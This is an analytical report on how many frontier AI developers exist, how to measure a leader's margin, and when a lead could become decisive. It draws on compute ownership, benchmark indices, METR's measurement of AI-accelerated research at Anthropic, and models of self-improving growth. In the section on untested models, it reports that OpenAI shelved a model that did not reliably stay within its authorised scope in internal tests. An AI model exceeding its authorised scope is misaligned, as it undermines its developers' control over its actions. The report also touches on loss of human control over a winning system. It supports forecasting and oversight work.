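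Revenue is harder to use. Google and Meta earn money from AI inside search, feeds and advertising, and they don't publish how much. Revenue shares can also change fast. Epoch reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so a revenue-based index from January would have been badly out of date by April.

### Firms, their suppliers or countries

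This section has so far counted developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so counting chip owners gives quite a different result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It puts the combined share of the five American "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), at 63% in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Ownership has thus become more concentrated, though in a different set of companies from the one that makes the best models. Microsoft and Amazon own many chips, but their own AI labs appear much less advanced than Google's or Meta's, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

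These figures also imply that governments and universities outside China own at most about a fifth of the world's AI compute. The hyperscalers, all private-sector companies, have 71%, Chinese companies have just over 5%, and SpaceXAI has about 3%. The real share owned by governments and universities outside China is probably much smaller than a fifth, because the remainder also includes other cloud companies, such as CoreWeave.

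An analyst might want to treat a developer and its supplier as one actor, especially when the supplier is also an investor, as Google is in Anthropic. Merging Anthropic with Google DeepMind in the compute table raises H from 0.22 to 0.32 and cuts the effective number from 4.5 to 3.1. But Anthropic's other main supplier is Amazon, which isn't in the table, so merging Anthropic with Amazon would leave the number of actors at five. There is also no obvious point at which to stop merging. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all signed cloud deals with Google, and Google rents compute from SpaceX, so merging every pair of companies linked by a rental contract would turn the whole American frontier into a single actor.

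The right unit depends on what the scenario is for. If it is about who decides to release a dangerous model, the developer is the natural unit, since a cloud company doesn't normally direct its customer's research. If it is about who could stop a developer by cutting off its chips, the owners of those chips matter more, and a developer with four suppliers is harder to stop than one with a single supplier. Ownership can be unclear. Epoch assigns it informally, and outside investors partly own some of the data centres that Epoch credits to SpaceXAI.

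Counting countries gives even smaller numbers. All three developers within 3 points of the top in October were American, so that rule gives one frontier country. A one-year rule would give two in cybersecurity, where the Chinese developer Z.ai lags by six to seven months. Training compute also points to two. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg uses Epoch's database of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models.

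China's 5% share of compute ownership is smaller than that of any top American hyperscaler. The figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled into China. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. Epoch doubts that smuggling could close the gap of millions of chips between Chinese companies and the hyperscalers, but smuggled chips could still help a single developer enough to change the count of frontier developers.

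### What pushes the number down

Cost is the most obvious pressure toward concentration. Belfield calculated that a frontier training run in 2030 might use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It would need 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which no university or start-up could raise. Chips are another obstacle, since many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies.

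Spending since then has gone in the direction Belfield expected. OpenAI's data centres had about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. Epoch also reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by around 30% in early 2026, and suspects that demand from OpenAI and Anthropic caused the increase. If so, the leaders' growth makes it more expensive for other developers to follow them.

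A developer with the best model earns more and can buy more compute for the next one. In an illustration from Epoch, the top two developers together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Epoch doesn't treat this as a forecast, and chip production would soon limit growth at that rate. Proprietary data may have a similar effect, since a company with many users can see which tasks its models fail at and train on them. Outsiders can't easily measure how much this helps.

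A developer can leave the frontier gradually, and SpaceX may turn out to be an example. It has rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, which is paying up to $15 billion a year for that and part of a second site. SpaceX is also expanding the second site, so it hasn't given up on its own models. But a developer that earns more from renting out data centres than from its own AI has a reason to gradually stop competing at the frontier.

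The Government Office for Science expects the frontier to stay highly concentrated towards 2030, while capabilities behind it become cheap and common.

### What pushes the number up

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology, according to research that Stewart summarises. Better chips and algorithms help everyone, and followers can copy what leaders have shown to work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive closed ones in less than a year.

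Whether better chips and algorithms bring more developers to the frontier depends on how one measures performance. Fogelson and colleagues compare a leader that spends exponentially more on training each year with a follower on a fixed budget. Both benefit from these improvements. Suppose the follower's effective compute quadruples every year as a result, while the leader's grows sixteenfold because its spending also rises. If both start with the same compute, the follower needs four years to reach 256 times that amount, and the leader needs two. After eight years, the follower is four years behind.

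On a test with a maximum score of 100%, the gap between the two still shrinks to zero, because both scores approach 100%. Fogelson and colleagues prove that this happens with any measure that has an upper limit. If performance rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap keeps growing. If a measure has no upper limit and grows reasonably regularly, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

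In one example, two software engineers use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants as few errors as possible between checks. As the follower's model gets close to making no errors in that time, this engineer stops caring which model to use. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible, and always gains from using the leader's model.

Whether a follower counts as a frontier developer can depend on how capability is measured. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that a general index built from many tests, much like the ECI, rises in line with the logarithm of compute. A follower with a fixed budget eventually fails any cut-off in points or months on such an index, but eventually passes any cut-off in percentage points on a single test with a maximum score. By their estimate, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.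 Models that are right 99% and 99.5% of the time would look level on the test, although the better one might have taken 90 times the compute to train.

In practice followers can raise their budgets, so the fixed-budget case probably makes catching up look too hard. But Epoch warns that test scores may understate the gap between open and closed models, because there is some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to the tests more aggressively. If so, a cut-off of six months or a year could include developers that don't belong at the frontier.

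New capital can bring new developers to the frontier or help lagging ones return to it. Meta is the largest current case. In 2025 it offered researchers enormous pay packages and signed large deals to rent compute in addition to using its own chips. Thinking Machines, a much younger company, released an open-weight model in November that scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index. The model is small, so its score is weak evidence of what the company could build with more compute, but it shows that a developer can train and release models while still being far from the frontier.

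State support can raise or lower the number of frontier developers. A government that pays for chips and power can sustain a developer that private investors would not fund. But Belfield's proposal for a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies would eventually merge the remaining projects into one.

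## How far ahead is the leader, and in what units?

CFG's clear front-runner is at least a year ahead, but an analyst can't observe that lead directly and has to infer it from test scores and release dates. The analyst could also state the margin in index points, computing power or the speed of a developer's research. The choice of unit often changes how big the lead appears, and sometimes which developer appears to be ahead.

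### Points on a test or an index

The simplest margin is the difference between two models' scores on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. It needs only two test runs, but it shrinks as both scores approach 100%. The ECI gets around this by combining many benchmarks. For each one, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the score to expect from a model of a given capability. The usual formula for such a curve is:

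expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise. Suppose a is 0.2 and one model is two points more capable than another. If the weaker model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the stronger model scores 60% and the weaker one 50%. If the weaker model is 20 points above the difficulty, they score 98.8% and 98.2%. The capability lead is the same in both cases, but the gap in scores is 10 percentage points on the harder test and only 0.6 on the easier one.

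Epoch scaled its index of general ability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. Scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other, and a ten-point gap should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. The index can mislead when a scenario is about one skill, because a specialised model may score low overall but be excellent in its own field.

The measurement error can be even larger than it was for o3. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro is nearly seven points wide, or about six months of progress at the average pace. If two models took the same tests, the difference between them may be more certain than either score, but a two-point lead is still weak evidence that one is more capable.

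Epoch's score for GPT-6 Astra has ranged from 166 to 169 as Epoch recalculated the index. According to SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter*, Astra entered at 169, six points above the previous record. Epoch probably hadn't yet scored Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days before Astra. Later in September, Epoch scored Astra at 167 and Fable 5.1 at 165.

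SentiSense reported that OpenAI's Astra was five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch. Artificial Analysis (2026) then gave the two models the same score on a revised version of its index. By November both companies had newer models, and Mynavi News reported in *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) that Anthropic was three points ahead on that index. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claims a 5.5-point lead on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work.

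| Measure, 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, at Astra's launch | GPT-6 Astra, 61 | Fable 5.1, 66 | Anthropic by 5 |
| Artificial Analysis index, revised, 9 September | GPT-6 Astra, 53 | Fable 5.1, 53 | Level |
| ECI, September | GPT-6 Astra, 167 | Fable 5.1, 165 | OpenAI by 2 |
| ECI, October | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | Opus 5.5, 169 | Level |
| Artificial Analysis index, November | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 | Fable 5.2, 65 | Anthropic by 3 |
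| Agents' Last Exam, November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Fable 5.2 | OpenAI by 5.5 |

There is some evidence for each company having led in the autumn of 2026, but the most defensible reading is that the two were about level.

When two models score the same, cost can show which is ahead. Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53, but Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. A customer with a fixed budget could have run Astra on more than twice as many tasks, so for that customer OpenAI was ahead.

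### The same model with two scores

The software that manages a model's memory and tools can affect the size of a lead as much as the model itself does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, gives only the higher figure.

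Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30% in July, so Astra leads it by about 32 points or about 70, depending on which Astra score you use. The larger figure is unfair because it compares Astra, in a set-up its developer helped design, with Opus 5, which had no such help. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, says an earlier OpenAI model went from about 7.8% to roughly 38% when its set-up let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history. That 30-point gain is nearly as large as Astra's lead in the standard set-up.

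The standard set-up is better for comparing models. But estimates of what each developer could do with its own system should use that developer's best set-up, and by that measure the standard score may be too low for all of them.

### From points to months

The frontier rises by an average of 14 points a year, so Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 in September equals 2/14 of a year of progress, or about seven weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before Astra came out, so the seven weeks are not a delay in release. They are also not a forecast of when Anthropic would catch up.

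The other way to state a margin in time is to wait until the follower matches the leader's score, then count the days between their releases. In October, Epoch scored Anthropic's Opus 5.5 level with Astra. If those scores are right, the lag was 19 days, from Astra's release to that of Opus 5.5 on 22 September. This method needs only scores and release dates, not an assumed pace of progress. But it gives an answer only after the follower has caught up, and scenario authors usually want to know about a lead that still exists. The result also depends on when each company chooses to release, and it can be quite different from an estimate based on the average pace of progress, as it was for open-weight models.

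Converting between points and months requires a pace, and the pace changes:

| Pace of the frontier | A 2-point lead equals | A 6-month lag equals |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points a year | 30 weeks | 1.75 points |
| 7 points a year | 15 weeks | 3.5 points |
| 14 points a year | 7 weeks | 7 points |
| 28 points a year | 4 weeks | 14 points |

A six-month lag is therefore a much smaller gap in capability when progress is slow. At 3.5 points a year, a follower six months behind trails the leader by less than two points, which the index can barely detect and the two companies' customers might not notice. At 28 points a year, the gap is 14 points, as much as the frontier now moves in a year. An author who keeps the lag at six months in both a slow and a fast scenario makes the leader's advantage in points eight times bigger in the fast one, perhaps without meaning to.

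The best score on the ECI has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, so a year's lead in 2023 was worth about as many points as a lead of six or seven months is now. The pace may still be rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several curves, some straight and some bending upward, predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. If the index is speeding up, dividing a lead in points by the index's average pace overstates the lead in time.

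Some authors convert points into the length of task a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A doubling now seems to correspond to fewer points. According to METR figures that the Government Office for Science cites, the horizon for software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is seven and a half doublings in 23 months. At its average pace, the index would have gained about 27 points over that period, which would make one doubling equal to about 3.6 points. A two-point lead means tasks 32% longer at the old rate and 47% longer at the newer one.

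The differences grow quickly with bigger leads. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, into 2.86 doublings, which raises the time horizon from about 12 hours to 87. Two doublings would have raised it to 48 hours. These figures are extrapolations from an index, not measurements of what the model did.

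### How often the lead changes hands

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. Mantell and Stewart report that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader changed 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the middle of 2026. The median leading model held first place for about seven weeks.

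At 14 points a year, 17 changes of leader in about 28 months work out to about two points per change. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 was therefore about as big as a typical new leader's improvement on the old record. The 17 changes seem to be between models, so they presumably include times when a company replaced its own leading model, and the lead probably passed between companies fewer than 17 times.

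Frequent changes of leader in a public ranking don't prove that nobody has a large lead. We would expect them if several developers were level, but they could also occur if one developer were well ahead and released each new model only after a rival had passed its previous one.

### The gap between the United States and China

Estimates of how far China is behind vary by method, and the narrowest compares index scores. In April 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 158 on the ECI and Qwen3.5-Omni, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 155, a gap of about eleven weeks at the average pace. The site had confirmed only one score on its list, and it was neither of these. The site also reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that American and Chinese models had traded the top place in performance rankings several times, which would mean there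 is no steady gap.

A second method measures the lead by how long others take to catch up. Epoch's estimate of four months for open-weight models in 2026 is a rough guide to China's lag, because the Government Office for Science describes China as the leader in open-weight systems. As long as the best open-weight model is Chinese, China's lag on the same tests can't be longer than the open-weight lag, and it could be shorter if a Chinese company has a better closed model. In cybersecurity alone, the lag was longer.

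Four months is probably the best starting estimate because it draws on many models and tests, but the real gap is more likely to be larger than smaller, since open-weight developers seem to tune their models to the tests more and American companies hold back some of their best models. The gap in chip ownership is far wider. The five American hyperscalers own more than ten times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies together. That ratio reflects what each country could build, and converting it into months requires assumptions about how well each uses its chips. All the time-based estimates would count as a narrow American lead in CFG's scenarios.

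### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer finds a method that gets the same result from half the calculation, its effective compute doubles although it has bought no new chips. In the model of Fogelson and colleagues, a leader's effective compute after t years is

C₀ × (g_i × g_a × g_h)^t

where C₀ is the starting amount, g_h is the yearly improvement in hardware per dollar, g_a is the yearly improvement in algorithms and data, and g_i is the yearly growth in what the leader invests in training. A follower on a fixed budget has the same formula without g_i.

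The ECI seems to rise with the logarithm of compute, so a given ratio of effective compute should always correspond to about the same number of points. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of Epoch's range, and better algorithms triple its effect each year. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year. If that growth adds 14 points a year to the index, a two-point lead means the leader has about 45% more effective compute than the follower (13.5^(2/14) ≈ 1.45).

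This unit suits scenarios about chip controls or investment, because governments and investors can change how much compute a developer has. It also avoids the problem with measures that have a limit, such as a model's loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The effective compute of the earlier leader and follower grows sixteenfold and fourfold a year. If both start with a loss of 1 and, as Fogelson and colleagues estimate, halving the loss takes 90 times the compute, the gap in loss rises to about 0.25 after three years and falls to about 0.15 after eight. Between years three and eight, the leader's advantage in effective compute grows from 64-fold to more than 65,000-fold.

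But the calculation requires knowing developers' training compute and the efficiency of their algorithms, both of which they keep secret. Fogelson and colleagues also assume that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms and data. If a developer keeps its methods to itself, that assumption fails, and comparing chips would understate its lead.

### Research speed

A leader may also be ahead because its AI speeds up its research. If AI doubles one developer's pace and does nothing for its rival's, the first achieves in six months what takes the other a year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure such a speed-up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

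METR found that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does.

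METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so a lead measured in raw compute would not have reflected it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the causes' effects are additive, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. Users of its best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such answers are hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company had asked the questions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight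 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Every model he tried implied that AI coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. But he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

A twelvefold gain for staff is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If the work that takes up half the time went 12 times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run, didn't speed up, overall progress would be about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

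These figures compare Anthropic with its own past, so they don't measure its lead over a rival. If AI has sped up OpenAI's research just as much, Anthropic has not gained on OpenAI. Measuring the lead would require the same measurement at both companies, and METR's report covers only Anthropic. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Developers have the most reason to withhold the figures that would best explain why they are ahead.

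### Models that outsiders can't test

Public rankings contain only models that outsiders can test, and three cases from 2026 show how far this can be from what developers have.

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations. Its best generally available model was Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 156 on the ECI in the list from Tech Jacks Solutions, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 158. But on its own version of the index, Anthropic put Mythos Preview nearly five points above Opus 4.7, relative to the company's earlier trend. If points on the two indices are about the same size, Mythos Preview would have scored 160 or 161 on the ECI. A ranking of generally available models had Anthropic two points behind OpenAI when it may have been two or three ahead. OpenAI might also have had a better unreleased model, so even this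 estimated lead is uncertain.

When OpenAI wrote about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August, it couldn't rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" level of cyber capability. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. For at least the four weeks in between, the highest ECI score among publicly available models was about six points below Astra's.

The third case is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved its planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in September. The next public Astra release was GPT-6.2, on 17 November. Until then, the rankings listed GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's best model, although the company had already trained a successor. Whether a shelved model should count toward a lead depends on what the scenario is about. A model that its developer can't trust is of limited use for research or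 products, but the company still knows how to train it, and someone who stole it could use it despite the test results.

Anthropic held models back in the same period. METR's report covers three unreleased models, whose training runs ended in July, between August and September, and between September and October. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three were better than any model the public had seen. Adding the newest internal models also raised the estimated acceleration of Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

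A three-month delay between training and release hides 3.5 points of progress at the average pace, and seven points at twice that pace. Both are larger than the two-point lead Astra had over Fable 5.1. If every developer waited equally long and progressed at the same speed, a public ranking would still have the right order, only three months late. But a developer that waits longer than the others, for example out of justified caution about a dangerous model, may have the most capable system and still look like a follower. Public models are also becoming harder to compare. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

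Safeguards can also hide part of a released model's ability. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. When Fable blocks a risky request in biology or cybersecurity, an older Opus model answers it, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). A test of Fable in these fields may therefore partly measure the older model. OpenAI left out nine tasks for this reason when it compared Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, according to Mynavi News. Public scores are therefore least reliable in the fields where governments would most want to know who leads. When Anthropic temporarily suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 earlier in 2026, its customers had to use weaker models or go to a competitor, although the company itself was as capable as before.

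A scenario author can decide how far apart the internal models are, but also has to decide what the governments and rivals in the story believe about the gap, because they would mostly see the public ranking. A government might loosen safety rules to help its own companies catch up, not knowing that they are already ahead.

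## When does a lead become decisive?

In the autumn of 2026 the leading AI companies were about equally capable, and the lead changed every few weeks. Many writers on AI strategy think a lead of a few months could abruptly become one that no rival can ever close. The leader would then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this expectation the "dominance doctrine". It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among others. He has written that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and he hopes democracies will hold it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, and that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal.

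The argument that a lead can become decisive has three premises. AI has to speed up AI research, so that whoever has the best system also improves it fastest. Followers must be unable to copy the results quickly enough to keep up. And better AI has to bring economic or military power. The doctrine also assumes that people can keep control of the winning system. Without that assumption, there is little reason to expect a human winner, however large the lead.

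### How a fixed lag becomes a growing advantage

Suppose a follower moves along the same path as the leader, a few months behind, without copying anything. Whether the leader's advantage grows then depends on the shape of the path.

Let A be capability, measured in something that can keep doubling, such as effective compute. If A grows at a constant rate g, then dA/dt = gA, and the leader's capability divided by the follower's is e^(g × lag), which is constant if the lag stays the same. For example, if capability doubles every six months and the follower stays three months behind, the leader will still be 1.41 times as capable in ten years.

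Now suppose that more capable AI also raises the growth rate:

dA/dt = A^(1+b), with b above 0

Dividing both sides by A^(1+b) and integrating gives A = (b × r)^(−1/b), where r is the time left before the curve diverges, meaning that it goes to infinity. The follower is on the same curve but has r + lag left. The ratio between them is therefore

((r + lag) / r)^(1/b)

The lag stays the same while r shrinks, so the ratio rises without limit. With b = 1, it takes these values:

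| Time the leader has left (r) | Follower 1 month behind | Follower 3 months behind | Follower 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.08 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.33 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 month | 2 | 4 | 13 |

It would be hard to tell early on which kind of growth is under way. Suppose the leader's capability is currently growing fast enough to double in six months, and the follower is three months behind. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is then 1.41 under exponential growth and 1.35 under hyperbolic growth (b = 1), where the curve diverges in just under nine months. Six months later, the ratio is still 1.41 under exponential growth but has risen to 2.1 under hyperbolic growth.

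The value of b depends on how much research speeds up as capability grows and how much harder further improvement becomes. If doubling capability multiplies research speed by 2^p and the work needed for the next 1% improvement by 2^q, then b = p − q. If both double, b is 0 and growth is exponential. If the work increases by more than the speed, b is negative and the lead fades. With b = −0.5, a developer that started three months before its rival is 1.78 times as capable after one year but only 1.11 times as capable after five.

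So the first premise requires AI's help to outpace the growing difficulty of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total, so research effort should accelerate sharply once AI can stand in for human researchers. But the paper predicts slower gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, than in mathematics or computer science. AI research includes both kinds of work, since an AI can test a small program in seconds but has to wait for a large training run.

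Money and competition can also make progress faster without making it self-reinforcing. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), stronger competition can speed up progress without by itself changing the threshold for runaway improvement. Closed laboratories exchange little with one another, so the gains from self-improvement are concentrated inside each one. The model's parameters are illustrative, so we can't use it to estimate how near that threshold is.

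No real system will follow the curve to infinity, because chips, energy and software efficiency all have limits. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* considers a million-fold gain, which might turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million much better ones. The paper describes its model as back-of-the-envelope and its specific numbers as very uncertain.

A limit on capability makes the lead temporary. Suppose b is 1, the follower is three months behind, and the leader reaches the limit with one month left on the curve. The leader is then four times as capable as the follower. Three months later the follower reaches the same limit and the ratio is back to 1. The lead is decisive only if the leader can do something lasting with it in those three months.

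### Can followers copy the leader?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected a decisive lead to come from a very fast takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a slower one might be enough. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that a 30-year lead in technology would have let a great power conquer the world in the industrial era, as the Germany of 1939 might have beaten the whole world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. He put the chance of one project getting such an advantage at 30% or more.

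The comparison with Germany is shaky, since an army sent back to 1910 would soon run short of fuel and spare parts. But Kokotajlo also modeled how a lead could last. Many projects make discoveries, and each decides whether to hoard them or publish them for everyone to use. The project with the largest hoard is therefore ahead, even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries. He didn't expect leaks to speed up as much as research would, because humans would still do the leaking. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

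A few months later he found that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose the leader has 100 discoveries that its follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 a year, so the leader is one year ahead. If everyone's research then becomes ten times faster, the same 100 discoveries give it a lead of about five weeks, and it needs 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

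His analogy is of two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows but the time gap stays at three seconds, which corresponds to the fixed lag in the formula above. Published research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through the whole transition would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

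The correction matters for any scenario that holds the lag constant. If b is 1 and shared progress keeps the leader's advantage at a ratio of 1.25, a three-month lag with a year left on the curve shrinks to about one week with a month left. Kokotajlo still thought that one company could gain a decisive advantage if it did around 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Progress is shared less when the leading companies publish less, and they already withhold a lot, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence about its research speed.

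Followers can also steal what the leader doesn't publish. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that current security cannot stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights, so a competitor may always be able to catch up by theft if it has the skill to use and improve what it steals. That would immediately cut the lag to almost nothing. But the thief also needs chips to run the model. A country with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies, and its automated research would be correspondingly slower.

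Rivals can imitate a leader without stealing anything. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's announcement and one graph made such systems much easier to reproduce. A company that sells access to its model also lets rivals train on the model's answers.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks copying the leader will become much harder once AIs do the research, because hardly any humans will know the important secrets and spies can't get hired to do the AIs' work. The commenter also expects the leader's AI to be better at defending against cyberattacks. This seems right for methods that researchers now carry in their heads, but it is less convincing for model weights, because an insider with access could copy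 the file without understanding it. Followers will probably find it harder to learn how the leader's next model works than to steal its current one.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might gain a decisive advantage without fighting anyone if its economy outgrew all others combined. Forethought notes that when all countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes never change. But once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can spend its output on making more labour, which produces more output, so growth can accelerate and a leader can pull further ahead. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains the accelerating growth of the past 10,000 years similarly. For most of that time, more output meant more people, who had more ideas, until richer families began having fewer children.

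For accelerating growth, Forethought uses the b = 1 case of the equation above. Each country's output is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k a constant. Take one economy that starts at 2 and another at 1, with no trade or copying between them. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, to 20, the smaller has reached only 1.8. The ratio has gone from 2 to 11.

Trade changes which economies to compare. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other three-quarters traded with one another, they would grow faster than it did. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave everyone else behind. Forethought thinks that the leader in AI could get there. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (An eightfold rise from 25%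 can't be literal. But if the ratio of American output to everyone else's goes from 1:3 to 8:3, the share is 73%.)

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to them. For example, an AI in Texas would teach German workers to build robots, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies want to make. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's controls on chip exports.

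A single company would find this harder, mainly because it has to build things. Forethought imagines one with a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, in a world that has $400 trillion. If rivals will catch up in nine months, the company's capital has to double every month to exceed that amount, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Forethought estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion when its monopoly ended. According to a later note on the essay, fast enough doubling is more plausible if the company first gets AI well beyond AGI.

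Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, shows that a lead can also compound when AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. His model follows the gaps between a leading and a following bloc in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have. Without the hardware and the initial head start, it reduces to two equations:

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

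dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

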